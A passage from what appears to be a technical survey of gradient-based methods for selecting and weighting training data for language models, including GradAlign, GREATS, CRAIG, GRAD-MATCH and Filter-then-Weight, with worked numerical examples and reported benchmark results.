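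Part of the gain may come from the filter also dropping rollouts whose main effect is to keep the model close to the original, since the reward-based target leaves out the penalty for departing from it. A toxicity score would not reflect any resulting loss of quality.

The same filter brought no lasting gain in mathematics. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition problems with GRPO, which generates a group of solutions to each problem and computes each solution's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. Each round had 128 problems with eight solutions each, rewarded by an automatic check of the final answer. Every fourth round, they computed a new target gradient for the expected reward from another 64 training problems, which increased the number of rollouts by an eighth.

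After 80 rounds, the models trained with standard GRPO and with the filter that dropped the same rollouts for the whole model both solved 63.0 per cent of about 4,500 test problems. The model trained with the filter that chose rollouts separately for each layer solved 63.8 per cent. Filtering may have helped less here than in detoxification because GRPO has no value network and this experiment used only a very small penalty for departing from the original model. The training gradient would then already be close to the gradient of the expected reward, leaving few errors for the filter to remove.

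### GradAlign

A developer can also choose which problems to train the model on, instead of filtering rollouts. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice in every round with a top-k rule. It generates several solutions to each candidate and target problem, computes their policy gradients, and keeps the candidates whose gradients have the highest cosine similarity to the average target gradient. It then trains the model on these problems with GRPO.

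The cosine, which ignores gradient length, has a theoretical justification here. GRPO divides each group's advantages by their standard deviation, which changes the length of a problem's gradient. Yang, Du and colleagues prove that if every solution is either right or wrong, the expected gradient still points in the same direction as the gradient of expected accuracy. They also give a counterexample for rewards that can take other values.

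In a typical round, GradAlign scores 5,120 problems using 16 solutions each, keeps 1,280 problems and trains on 128 solutions to each. Scoring therefore requires about half as many solutions as training. Yang, Du and colleagues put the total extra computation at about 65 per cent, so comparing methods after equal numbers of training steps favours GradAlign.

The first GradAlign experiment tested whether the method can avoid useless problems. Coin flips replaced the rewards for half the training problems, the model was Qwen3-8B-Base, and the target set was problems from a 2022 mathematics competition. The table compares GradAlign with random selection, a rule that prefers problems the model solves about half the time, and LearnAlign, which compares gradients within the pool and uses no target set.

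| Method | Corrupted problems selected at the start (%) | At step 100 (%) | Average test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 17.8 | 29.9 | 44.4 |
| LearnAlign | 33.5 | 47.5 | 39.1 |
| Random | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.2 |
| Nearest to half solved | 81.8 | 87.1 | 15.2 |

The last rule fails because a problem with coin-flip rewards appears to be solved about half the time. Ranking by inner product also did worse than ranking by cosine. A coin-flip reward gives a gradient that is mostly noise. If that gradient is large, its inner product with the target can be large by chance, but its cosine with the target will usually be near zero.

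In a second experiment, problems from an arithmetic game called Countdown made up 12 per cent of the pool and were the only target. GradAlign kept the top 5 per cent of the pool, and 93 per cent of its first selection came from Countdown. After 50 steps, the model solved 34.0 per cent of the test problems, compared with 28.2 per cent for LearnAlign and 10.4 per cent for random selection. With ten target problems instead of 100, accuracy was still 32.7 per cent.

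By step 50, the share of Countdown problems in the selection had fallen to 62 per cent. In the first experiment, the share of corrupted problems rose over time. The ranking therefore seems to separate good candidates from bad less well as training continues, even with fresh gradients.

The gains were smaller on a large web collection in which most problems were valid but of little use. GradAlign averaged 47.1 per cent over the test sets, compared with 45.0 for random selection. One of these runs used a target set that mixed two benchmarks and averaged their gradients. Compared with random selection, accuracy rose by 4.1 points on the held-out TheoremQA problems but by only 0.2 points on the held-out SuperGPQA problems, although it rose by 3.9 points on the SuperGPQA problems in the target set. Yang, Du and colleagues did not test a subtask rule, so it is unclear whether scoring each benchmark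 separately would have helped.

Zhang and colleagues later repeated two of the experiments. In their version of the coin-flip test, 27.3 per cent of the problems selected using full gradients were corrupted, compared with 29.7 per cent using output-layer gradients. On Countdown, the model trained on data selected using output-layer gradients reached the final accuracy of random selection in 15 steps, 70 per cent fewer than random selection took.

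## Greedy construction of the subset

Unlike the top-k rule, *greedy construction* keeps the redundancy penalty. It avoids an exhaustive search by choosing examples one at a time. It starts with an empty subset, adds the candidate that most improves the objective given the examples already chosen at each step, and stops after k additions.

### The algorithm and its cost

Let s be the sum of the gradients chosen so far. While the subset is incomplete, the developer can measure its error as ‖s/k − ĝ‖², which treats the empty places as zero vectors. Adding candidate i changes this error by

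(1/k²) (‖g_i‖² − 2⟨g_i, kĝ − s⟩)

The vector kĝ − s is the *residual*, the part of the target that the chosen gradients do not yet supply. The algorithm follows directly:

1. Set s to zero.
2. For each remaining candidate, compute ⟨g_i, kĝ − s⟩ − ½‖g_i‖².
3. Select the candidate with the highest value and add its gradient to s.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subset has k examples.

Each round computes one inner product per remaining candidate, so choosing k examples from n candidates takes about nk inner products. With the pool size, budget and projected gradient dimension used in LESS, that is about 30 trillion multiplications per checkpoint, 13,500 times as many as for a top-k ranking. This is still a small part of the total computation, because LESS does about as much arithmetic to project the gradients of 27 candidates.

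With a precomputed Gram matrix, the developer no longer needs the gradients during selection. After choosing example j, they subtract ⟨g_i, g_j⟩ from the score of each remaining candidate i. Hu and colleagues accordingly estimate that greedy construction takes on the order of nk more operations than the top-k rule. But building the full matrix for the LESS pool takes 36 billion inner products, ten times as many as greedy construction needs without it, so it is better to compute only the columns for the examples the algorithm selects. For an online batch of 128 candidates, the full matrix has only 8,256 distinct entries.

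### Two greedy rules on the five candidates

In the five-candidate example, the budget is two and the residual starts at (2, 2). The table gives each candidate's inner product with the residual in the first round, and the value from step 2, which is that inner product minus half the candidate's squared length.

| Candidate | Inner product with residual | Value from step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 0) | 6 | 1.5 |
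| B = (2.5, 0) | 5 | 1.875 |
| C = (0, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| D = (1, 0.5) | 3 | 2.375 |
| E = (−1, −2) | −6 | −8.5 |

The full rule selects D, which leaves a residual of (1, 1.5). In the second round it selects C, and the final matching error is 0.3125.

A simpler rule ignores the length of each candidate's gradient and selects the candidate with the largest inner product with the residual. It starts with A, which leaves a residual of (−1, 2), and then selects C because B's inner product with the new residual is −2.5. The error is 0.25, slightly lower than with the full rule, although the simpler rule measures each step less accurately. Filter-then-Weight uses a version of the simpler rule for its first stage, while *orthogonal matching pursuit* also refits the weights of the chosen examples after each pick. SAFE-DRIFT also builds its subset greedily, with an added limit on effects outside the target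 task.

Neither rule finds {B, C}, whose error is 0.0625, because a greedy algorithm chooses one example at a time rather than comparing pairs. Once it has chosen D or A, it cannot remove that example.

An exchange step would fix both results, since replacing D or A with B gives the best pair. But when selecting 1,350 examples from a pool of 270,000, checking every possible exchange once means evaluating 363 million swaps. GREATS and the other greedy methods described below omit this step.

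### GREATS

Wang, Wu and colleagues presented GREATS, which selects part of each training batch, at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. Suppose the algorithm has already chosen some examples with gradient sum s. A step on them would move the parameters from θ to θ − ηs. Wang, Wu and colleagues treat this as a "virtual model" and ask how much candidate i would lower the validation loss from there. To first order, the answer is

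η⟨g_i, ∇L_val(θ − ηs)⟩

Computing the validation gradient at a new virtual model after every pick would require another backward pass each time. A second expansion avoids this:

∇L_val(θ − ηs) ≈ g_val − ηHs

where g_val is the validation gradient at θ and H is the Hessian of the validation loss. Each chosen example therefore changes the target against which the algorithm scores the remaining candidates. If a step on the chosen examples would already do most of what candidate i does, the corrected target has little left in common with g_i.

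With the identity matrix in place of H, the method runs within one training step as follows:

1. Put the batch and the validation examples through the model together, and use ghost products to get the inner products between all of them.
2. Give each candidate the score η⟨g_i, g_val⟩.
3. Select the candidate with the highest score, and subtract η²⟨g_i, g_j⟩ from the score of every remaining candidate i, where j is the example just selected.
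4. Repeat step 3 until k examples are selected, then update the model on those examples.

The first expansion is linear in g_i, so the score leaves out the curvature along the candidate's own gradient. GREATS therefore resembles the simpler of the two greedy rules and tends to favour candidates with large gradient norms.

The two methods also differ in the strength of the penalty. Both select the candidate with the largest ⟨g_i, ĝ − cs⟩, with c = 1/k for plain matching and c = η for GREATS. In the five-candidate example, both start with A. B then scores 2.5 − 7.5c and C scores 2, so C comes next only if c is above 1/15. Fine-tuning uses much smaller learning rates than that, so GREATS would select {A, B}, as the top-k rule does.

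In their fine-tuning experiments on MMLU, Wang, Wu and colleagues kept two examples from each batch of four at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. With the identity matrix in place of the Hessian, these settings make the penalty about 25,000 times weaker than in plain matching. The penalty could be much stronger with the true Hessian, since the loss may curve sharply in some directions, and Adam's rescaling can also make the real step much longer than ηs. The researchers justify the identity matrix on the grounds that the Hessian is often diagonally dominant near a minimum, but this does not imply that its diagonal entries are close to 1. When they checked the approximation on GPT-2, the interaction term that improved the predictions used the actual Hessian, so the check supports the exact correction more than the identity approximation.

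GREATS improved training. On nine MMLU subjects, Llama-2-7B scored 54.2 per cent with GREATS and 50.4 per cent when it trained on every example in each batch. On TyDiQA, Mistral-7B scored 55.0 with GREATS and 54.3 without it. The validation sets had only five and ten examples respectively, and on MMLU even two were enough to lower the test perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text). Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that the selected examples may mainly teach the model the unusual format of the test. The accuracy on each MMLU subject is an even percentage, as it would be with 50 questions per subject. In that case, the model answered 17 more of the 450 questions correctly with GREATS. The improvement was marginal in a pre-training run whose validation data came from the same source as the training data.

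With ghost products, GREATS processed 71.3 examples per second when training a small GPT-2 model, compared with 76.2 for ordinary training and 4.2 when the program computed every gradient separately.

Later comparisons give mixed results. Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, keeping 64 examples from each batch of 128. Averaged over eight tests, GREATS scored 62.4 per cent and random selection 60.1 per cent. On four chemistry tasks, GREATS did no better than random selection. Chen and colleagues found that with Llama-3.1-8B, GREATS needed 88 per cent as many steps as full-batch training to reach the same final accuracy, but 96 per cent as much time, because selection slowed each step.

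Because the redundancy penalty is so weak, most of the gains probably come from the alignment scores.

### When greedy selection has a guarantee

Greedy selection has a guarantee for submodular functions that are also *monotone*, meaning that adding an example never lowers the value. If the empty set has value zero, the k examples it selects achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the highest value of any subset of that size.

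For the proof, suppose the current subset falls short of the best one by some amount. By monotonicity, adding all k examples of the best subset would close that gap. By submodularity, the gains from adding each of those examples separately sum to at least as much, so one of them must close at least 1/k of the gap. The greedy pick does at least as well, so after k rounds the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which is never more than 1/e.

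The matching error does not meet these conditions. The natural function to maximise is the reduction in error from its starting value of ‖ĝ‖², which is 2 in the five-candidate example. A alone lowers the error to 1.25, but adding B raises it to 4.06, so the function is not monotone. It is not submodular either. Adding E raises the error by 4.25 when the subset is empty but by only 2.75 when it is {A}, because E cancels part of A's excess in the first parameter. Any two candidates whose gradients have a negative inner product violate submodularity in this way. Without E, the function would be submodular but still not monotone.

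Greedy selection still has a guarantee, though a smaller one, under a weaker condition than submodularity. A monotone function has *submodularity ratio* γ if the gains from adding several examples separately always sum to at least γ times the gain from adding them together. Greedy selection then achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, which is 63 per cent for γ = 1 but only about 10 per cent for γ = 0.1. Wang, Wu and colleagues conjectured that the GREATS objective might be weakly submodular in this sense, but it is not monotone, so this guarantee would not apply.

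Agrawal and colleagues obtain a guarantee by letting the selected examples have unequal weights. This makes the objective monotone, because an unhelpful example can have a weight of zero, and they prove that γ is positive. Their method, PartitionSel, also limits how many examples come from each source. It averaged 63.6 per cent on the mathematics tests, 1.2 points more than GREATS.

The guarantee for PartitionSel is a fraction of the best value equal to

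(1 + C/c)^(−2)

where C is the largest squared length of a gradient in the batch and c is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of any group of up to 2k examples. If the batch contains two gradients of length one with a cosine of 0.99, c is at most 0.01 and the guaranteed fraction is below 0.0001. The theorem therefore promises almost nothing when the batch contains near-duplicates, which is when a redundancy penalty matters most. Greedy selection can still do far better than its worst case, as Chen and colleagues found on small batches.

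### CRAIG and coverage of the whole pool

CRAIG meets the conditions for the 63 per cent guarantee by replacing the gradient error with an upper bound. Its target is the sum of all the gradients in the pool. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues assign every pool example to the selected example with the most similar gradient and weight each selected example by the number of examples assigned to it. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the full gradient and the weighted sum is at most

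L(S) = Σ_i min_{j∈S} ‖g_i − g_j‖

with i running over the whole pool. This is a *facility-location* problem, like placing a fixed number of warehouses so that the total distance from customers to their nearest warehouse is as small as possible. The reduction in L from a fixed starting value is monotone, because another representative can only shorten distances. It is also submodular, because a new representative helps less when others are already nearby. However, the guarantee covers only the reduction, so the bound that remains can be many times the smallest possible one.

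In the five-candidate example, CRAIG first selects D, which has the smallest total distance to the others. It then selects E, the example that D represents worst. D represents four examples, including itself, and E represents only itself, so the weighted sum is (3, 0), compared with (5.5, 0.5) for the pool. The actual error is 2.55, below the bound of 5.45. For targeted selection, {D, E} is one of the worst pairs, with a matching error of 4.06. E opposes the target, but CRAIG includes it because it has to represent the whole pool.

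The same preference is a problem when some of the data are wrong. Chen and colleagues corrupted 20 per cent of the responses in a fine-tuning pool and trained Llama-3.1-8B on a selected half of each batch. Corrupted examples made up 29.8 per cent of CRAIG's selection and 9.8 per cent of GREATS's. The model trained with CRAIG averaged 49.8 per cent on four tests and the one trained with GREATS averaged 52.7, compared with 49.6 for a random half and 51.1 for the full batch. Corrupted examples probably have unusual gradients that clean examples cannot represent, which would make CRAIG more likely to select them.

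CRAIG was nevertheless effective for its original purpose of speeding up training. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues prove that if the gradients are smooth and the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount μ, training on the subset with shrinking steps ends within 2ε/μ of the best parameters, where ε is the largest gradient error over all parameter values. On a land-cover dataset of 581,012 examples, logistic regression on a 10 per cent subset reached a similar loss to training on all the data, 2.5 to 4.5 times faster depending on the optimiser. For neural networks, the gradients change during training, so CRAIG selects a new subset every epoch or every few epochs, using only output-layer gradients.

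Submodularity also allows faster algorithms. An example's gain cannot increase as the subset grows, so its gain from an earlier round is an upper bound on its current gain. *Lazy evaluation* skips candidates whose upper bound is below the best gain already found in the current round. *Stochastic greedy* evaluates only a random sample of candidates in each round, which reduces the total number of evaluations from order nk to order n but slightly weakens the guarantee.

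In *Efficient Content-based Recommendation Model Training via Noise-aware Coreset Selection*, Tran, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply stochastic greedy to CRAIG's objective for models that predict clicks. Models trained on 1 per cent of the data recovered 93 to 95 per cent of full-data performance. Because clicks are noisy labels, the method corrects the labels during selection and afterwards drops the examples on which the model is most uncertain.

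### The query-based graph cut

The graph-cut method of Zhao and colleagues is closer to target matching. Its objective rewards similarity to the target examples and penalises similarity within the subset:

f(S) = Σ_{i∈S} R_i − λ Σ_{i≠j∈S} w_ij

The relevance R_i is the sum of the cosines between example i and each target example. The penalty w_ij is one plus the cosine between examples i and j, and λ sets its strength. Both terms combine the checkpoints from a LESS-style warm-up, weighted by learning rate. At each step, the algorithm adds the example with the highest value of

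R_i − 2λ Σ_{j∈S} w_ij

For a fixed subset size k, the constant 1 in w_ij adds the same amount to every subset's penalty, so it doesn't affect which subset is best. The objective is therefore the matching objective for normalised gradients with an adjustable penalty, and the two are equivalent when λ = m/(2k), where m is the number of target examples. For MMLU, with 285 target examples and a budget of 1,350, this λ is about 0.11. Zhao and colleagues tested values from 0.2 to 10. Accuracy varied by only 1.1 points and was best at a small λ. Even a λ of 0.2 would make the penalty about twice as strong as in plain matching, so this method tests the value of avoiding redundancy much more directly than GREATS does.

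The constant makes every w_ij non-negative, so the objective is submodular. Using a constant in the same way would make the matching objective submodular too, but neither objective is monotone, because adding a redundant example can still lower the value. For non-negative submodular functions that are not monotone, a randomised greedy algorithm guarantees 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the best value. Zhao and colleagues use the ordinary greedy algorithm because it is simple and stable in practice, and they claim no guarantee for it.

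The full method, QSGS, also adds as many as ten synthetic examples, generated by the warm-up model, to supply directions of the target gradient that the selected examples lack. The table compares QSGS with LESS at a budget of 0.5 per cent of the pool.

| Model | MMLU, LESS | MMLU, QSGS | TyDiQA, LESS | TyDiQA, QSGS | BBH, LESS | BBH, QSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.2 | 47.9 | 50.2 | 52.3 | 38.3 | 40.1 |
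| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 60.4 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5 | 68.3 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 62.9 | 63.9 |

QSGS scored higher in all nine comparisons, by 1.6 points on average, and with Mistral-7B it came within 0.2 points of training on the full pool. But LESS was a weak baseline at this budget. With Llama-2-7B, BM25, which ranks examples by the words they share with the target examples, beat LESS on both MMLU and BBH, scoring 46.6 and 39.8.

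The advantage over LESS shrank as the budget grew, which is expected if near-duplicates matter most when the subset is small. On MMLU with Llama-2-7B, it was 2.7 points at 0.5 per cent of the pool, 2.2 at 1 per cent and 0.9 at 5 per cent.

Only part of the advantage comes from the graph cut. In the same MMLU test at the smallest budget, ranking by the method's own relevance scores gave 45.9, which is 0.7 points more than LESS. The graph cut raised this to 47.4, and the synthetic examples added the last 0.5. The graph cut's 1.5-point gain is about three times the standard deviation between repeated runs.

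Zhao and colleagues also tried a facility-location objective that covered the target examples instead of the pool, but it did worse than the top-k rule. After about ten picks, every target example had a similar example in the subset, so the remaining candidates' gains fell almost to zero and the rest of the selection was effectively random. The graph cut doesn't have this problem because its relevance term counts every similar example, not just the closest one.

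Accuracy was highest when the algorithm compared candidates using gradients projected to 1,024 dimensions, and it fell to 45.1 with unprojected gradients. Zhao and colleagues argue that cosines between vectors with very many dimensions are all close to zero, so the penalty disappears, and that projection restores meaningful similarities. But random projection preserves inner products on average. It adds noise to the cosines without making them larger overall, so the cause of the drop remains unclear.

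## Giving the selected examples unequal weights

If every selected example counts equally, the developer can improve the match only by exchanging examples. With unequal weights in the training loss, the developer can also adjust how much each example contributes. In the five-candidate example, the best pair, {B, C}, has a matching error of 0.0625. Weights of 2/7 on B, 3/7 on C and 2/7 on D reproduce the target gradient exactly:

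(2/7)(2.5, 0) + (3/7)(0, 2) + (2/7)(1, 0.5) = (1, 1)

These weights add up to one, so the result is still an average. If the weights don't have to add up to one, two examples are enough, with weights of 0.4 on B and 0.5 on C.

### From a search to a least-squares problem

With a weight w_i for each candidate, the matching error becomes

‖Σ_i w_i g_i − ĝ‖²

Equal-weight selection allows each w_i to be only 0 or 1/k. If the weights can be any numbers, the error is a quadratic function with no false minima, and setting its derivatives to zero gives one linear equation per candidate:

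Σ_j ⟨g_i, g_j⟩ w_j = ⟨g_i, ĝ⟩

This is ordinary least squares, with the Gram matrix on the left side of the equation and the alignment scores on the right. The solution may give non-zero weights to the whole pool. Limiting it to k non-zero weights means searching over subsets again, and Balles, Archambeau and Zappella (2023) note in *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* that this makes the problem NP-hard again.

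The limit on the number of examples matters less when the subset is large. If the weights can't be negative, some best solution has at most as many non-zero weights as each gradient has entries. LESS projects its gradients to 8,192 entries, which is below the budget of 13,500 examples. A single least-squares fit over the pool could therefore replace the search, although it would match the target only in the projected space. The search is still needed for a budget of 1,350, because the fit could give non-zero weights to more examples than that.

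Negative weights cause a different problem, because they train the model to make an example's response less probable. Near-duplicates can easily produce them. If the only candidates have gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), matching (1, 1) exactly requires weights of −9 on the first and 10 on the second. If a training step then changes the second gradient to (1, −0.1), the same weights give (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the target.

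Requiring non-negative weights prevents this. The best weights are then 0 and 1.09, with a matching error of 0.80. The match is poor, but it no longer depends on a small difference between two large terms. *Regularisation* has a similar effect. It penalises large weights by adding λ Σ w_i² to the matching error. With λ = 0.1, the weights become 0.05 and 0.95.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit and GRAD-MATCH

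GRAD-MATCH chooses examples and weights together, using an algorithm from signal processing called orthogonal matching pursuit:

1. Start with no examples and set the residual r to the target gradient.
2. Select the candidate whose gradient has the largest inner product with r.
3. Solve the least-squares problem again for the weights of all the selected examples.
4. Set r to the target gradient minus the weighted sum, and return to step 2 until the subset has k examples or the error is small enough.

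In the five-candidate example, the algorithm can start with A, which gets a weight of 1/3 and leaves a residual of (0, 1). B is parallel to A, so its inner product with the residual is now zero. The algorithm selects C next, and weights of 1/3 on A and 1/2 on C match the target exactly. Without regularisation, the residual after each fit is perpendicular to every selected gradient, so adding a duplicate of a selected example would not improve the fit.

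Killamsetty and colleagues compare the absolute values of the inner products in step 2 and allow negative weights. E's inner product with the target is −3, so E ties with A, whose inner product is 3. If the algorithm starts with E, it selects A next and ends with weights of −1/2 on E and 1/6 on A. This also matches the target exactly, but the negative weight trains the model against E. *PICore* (2025) describes a version of GRAD-MATCH that avoids this by using signed inner products and fitting only non-negative weights.

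A convergence bound supports minimising the weighted error. For convex losses, Killamsetty and colleagues prove that the lowest target loss reached during training exceeds the minimum by at most a term that shrinks as the number of steps grows, plus a constant times the average matching error (here the distance, not its square).

GRAD-MATCH keeps each subset for 20 epochs, and regularisation stops a few examples from dominating training in that time. When Killamsetty and colleagues selected 10 per cent of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, accuracy was poor with λ = 0 and with large values of λ, and it was highest at λ = 0.5. Regularisation also provides a greedy guarantee, equal to a fraction of the best possible value of at least

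1 − exp(−λ / (λ + kM²))

where M is an upper bound on the length of a gradient. But with λ = 0.5, k = 1,000 and M = 1, this is only 0.05 per cent.

To save time, GRAD-MATCH uses output-layer gradients, and one variant selects whole mini-batches instead of single examples. This variant was tested by training an image classifier on all of CIFAR-10 at first, then on a selected portion. With 10 per cent of the data selected, training was seven times as fast as full training, and accuracy was 2.8 percentage points lower. With 30 per cent, training was three times as fast and accuracy was 0.9 points lower.

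In those runs the target was the gradient of the training set itself. In another experiment, Killamsetty and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the images from 30 per cent of the classes and matched the gradient of a clean validation set. GRAD-MATCH and its variants beat the other selection methods on CIFAR-10 and in all but one setting on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On MNIST, one variant also beat training on all the imbalanced data.

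For language models, *TAGCOS* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) runs the same algorithm separately within each cluster of an instruction pool, but it matches the cluster's average gradient rather than a target task's.

### Methods that use the weights only for selection

Orthogonal matching pursuit solves a least-squares problem for every example it adds, which is slow when the subset has thousands of examples. *Influential Language Data Selection via Gradient Trajectory Pursuit* (Deng, Li and Li, 2024) instead adds many examples in each round. Its algorithm finds the 2k candidates with the highest inner products with the residual and adds them to the current subset. It fits non-negative weights to the enlarged subset, keeps the k examples with the largest weights and refits their weights. It usually converges in about five rounds and is up to 17 times as fast as orthogonal matching pursuit.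 It returns the selected examples without their weights.

Gradient Trajectory Pursuit also changes the target by joining the gradients from several warm-up checkpoints end to end, so one set of weights has to match the target gradient at every checkpoint.

Deng and colleagues first tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, using the pool's own average gradient as the target. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on 1,000 of 10,000 examples. It predicted 72.1 per cent of the next actions correctly, compared with 61.3 per cent after random selection and 41.6 per cent after top-k selection. The three highest-scoring top-k examples all came from the same task in the same room. Selecting twice as many examples raised top-k accuracy only to 43.2 per cent.

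They then selected 1,353 examples for Mistral-7B, 0.5 per cent of the pool used by LESS, and compared the results with LESS's at ten times that budget. Gradient Trajectory Pursuit scored 64.5 on TyDiQA and 60.0 on BBH, while LESS scored 60.3 and 56.0. On MMLU, Gradient Trajectory Pursuit scored 62.0 and LESS 61.8, both below the 62.4 that the model scored without fine-tuning.

In *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) derive the weights from the second-order estimate of the target loss instead of a distance between gradients. Minimizing this estimate without constraints has an exact solution, but that solution can contain negative and very large weights. In a small linear regression, the unconstrained weights stopped being valid after one training step. Nikdan and colleagues therefore require the weights to be non-negative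 and have a fixed total, and they penalize the squared weights.

They also found that at fine-tuning learning rates the second-order term is negligible, and they drop it. Without that term, the solution is

w_i = max(0, (p_i − τ) / λ)

where p_i is the alignment score of example i and τ is the number that gives the weights the required total. Examples with higher scores get larger weights, and those with scores below τ get none. The developer adjusts λ until exactly k weights are positive, so the selected examples are simply the k with the highest scores. This makes Influence Distillation a top-k rule, with no penalty for redundancy. Nikdan and colleagues score each target example separately and select by round-robin. They train without the weights, because including them did not improve performance.

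It reduces computation mainly by calculating full gradients for only 4,096 randomly chosen *landmark* examples and estimating the other gradients from a representation of each example that takes less computation. Selecting 10,000 examples from 200,000 took about a third as much computation as it did with RDS+, the method based on hidden states. The table gives the average improvement over random selection across six tasks.

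| Model | Influence Distillation | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.30 | 1.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.77 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.52 | 4.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.18 | −0.28 |

Most of the large gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B comes from one reading-comprehension test, on which the standard deviation between runs was 13 points.

### Weighting whole datasets

A developer may have to decide which datasets to license after seeing only a few examples from each. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (Zeng, Jung et al., 2026) applies weighted matching to this problem with a method called *kernel mean matching*. Each dataset has one average gradient and one weight. Because there are tens of datasets instead of hundreds of thousands of examples, the Gram matrix is small enough for a standard solver to find the best weights directly.

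Zeng and colleagues allow negative weights but limit the sum of the absolute weights. Negative weights are safer here because the developer uses the weights only to rank datasets, then leaves out those with negative weights and divides the training steps equally among the selected ones. But a dataset with a negative weight is not always harmful. In the near-duplicate example, the gradient with a weight of −9 has a positive inner product with the target, and its weight is negative only because it corrects an excess from the other gradient.

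The paper's example has a target gradient of (1, 1), two identical datasets, each with gradient (1, 0.1), and a third with gradient (0, 1). Weights of 1, 0 and 0.9 match the target exactly, but so do weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, which have the same total. The method therefore includes the third dataset but does not favor using one copy of the duplicated dataset over using both.

The benefit of the redundancy penalty depended on which vectors represented the datasets. Zeng and colleagues trained a model on Danish plus each of the 56 possible sets of three languages from a list of eight. With gradients from the starting model, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual drops in validation loss was −0.17 without the penalty and −0.13 with it. With *task vectors*, which are the change in the model's parameters after many steps of training on a dataset, the correlation was 0.18 without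 the penalty and 0.40 with it, and only the 0.40 was statistically significant.

The gains in test scores were mostly small. In supervised fine-tuning for Danish and Marathi, adding kernel mean matching raised the best score by about 0.1 points. In an instruction-following experiment with task vectors, it raised the best score by 0.4 to 2.0 points on four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, even though the rankings came from the smallest model.

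### Filter-then-Weight

Wang and colleagues train with the weights, but they calculate them only after choosing the examples. At each training step, Filter-then-Weight works in two stages:

1. Select the candidate with the largest inner product with the residual, subtract its whole gradient from the residual and repeat until the batch is full.
2. Fit non-negative weights to the selected examples once, with regularisation, and update the model with the weighted sum.

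Without Adam's rescaling, the first stage selects A and then C in the five-candidate example, as the simpler greedy rule does. Without regularisation, the second stage gives them the same weights as orthogonal matching pursuit does. Subtracting whole gradients penalises redundancy k times as strongly as plain matching, which subtracts only 1/k of each gradient.

To account for Adam, the method multiplies the target gradient by the frozen preconditioner described earlier. The Gram matrix still uses plain gradients, so the fit makes the combined plain gradient resemble the rescaled target, and Adam then rescales the result again. Suppose Adam halves the first entry and doubles the second, as in the earlier example. The target (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2), and an exact fit would produce a step of (0.25, 4). Wang and colleagues start from an objective in which the step should match the original target,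 (1, 1). Matching it would require rescaled gradients in the Gram matrix too.

They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B with about 270,000 instructions and a budget of 5 per cent. For Llama, the method selected eight of 32 candidates at each step and estimated the target gradient from 16 target examples. For Qwen, it selected six of 24 and used eight target examples. Wang and colleagues adapted LESS to select data online, as the other methods do. The next table shows the scores at the end of the budget, with standard deviations across random seeds.

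| Test and model | LESS | GREATS | GRAD-MATCH | Filter-then-Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA, Llama | 46.9 ± 0.9 | 47.2 ± 1.1 | 44.2 ± 0.9 | 48.7 ± 2.7 |
| TyDiQA, Qwen | 43.6 ± 0.3 | 42.7 ± 0.9 | 43.1 ± 1.1 | 44.8 ± 1.0 |
| MMLU, Llama | 29.7 ± 1.3 | 29.6 ± 0.4 | 28.8 ± 0.6 | 30.9 ± 0.0 |
| MMLU, Qwen | 46.0 ± 0.4 | 46.1 ± 0.4 | 45.0 ± 0.7 | 46.2 ± 0.7 |

Filter-then-Weight had the highest average in every row, but often by less than the spread between seeds. On TyDiQA with Llama, it scored 1.5 points higher than GREATS, but its own standard deviation was 2.7. On MMLU, the Llama model scored only a few points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and all the Qwen scores except GRAD-MATCH's were nearly equal. A Filter-then-Weight step took 6.5 seconds, compared with 5.8 for training on all the candidates and 12.1 for GRAD-MATCH.

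Wang and colleagues then changed parts of the method and trained Llama for TyDiQA again. Without the non-negativity requirement, training diverged within a few hundred steps, though they ran this version with only one seed and the others with several.

| Version | Best score by step 2,000 | Score at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.9 ± 1.7 | 48.7 ± 2.7 |
| Top-k filter, with weights | 48.7 ± 1.9 | 45.1 ± 1.2 |
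| Adam-rescaled scores, no weights | 47.2 ± 2.6 | 46.9 ± 0.9 |
| Plain gradients, no weights | 47.0 ± 1.4 | 47.0 ± 1.4 |
| Plain gradients, with weights | 46.4 ± 6.1 | 45.7 ± 5.3 |

With plain gradients, adding the weighting stage lowered the average and made the results vary far more between seeds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the fit needs Adam's rescaling, because otherwise it follows noisy directions that differ from the step Adam takes. With a top-k filter, the weighted version peaked as high as the full method but then lost 3.6 points. They attribute the drop to redundant examples, which take up places in the batch and then get a weight of zero.

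The benefit of the weights themselves is less clear, because no version combines the greedy filter with equal weights. The full method selects candidates greedily, while the versions without weights rank them by score, so these versions differ from the full method in both selection and weighting. The closest comparison is between the two versions that rank by Adam-rescaled scores. Adding weights raised the peak score from 47.2 to 48.7 but lowered the final score from 46.9 to 45.1.

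### Matching the noise in the target

A weighted subset that matches the estimated target gradient exactly also reproduces any error in the estimate. Suppose again that the true gradient in the five-candidate example is (0.7, 1.2) instead of (1, 1). The squared distance from the true gradient is then 0.13 for any weighted subset that matches the estimate exactly, but only 0.0425 for the equally weighted pair {C, D}, which matches the estimate less closely.

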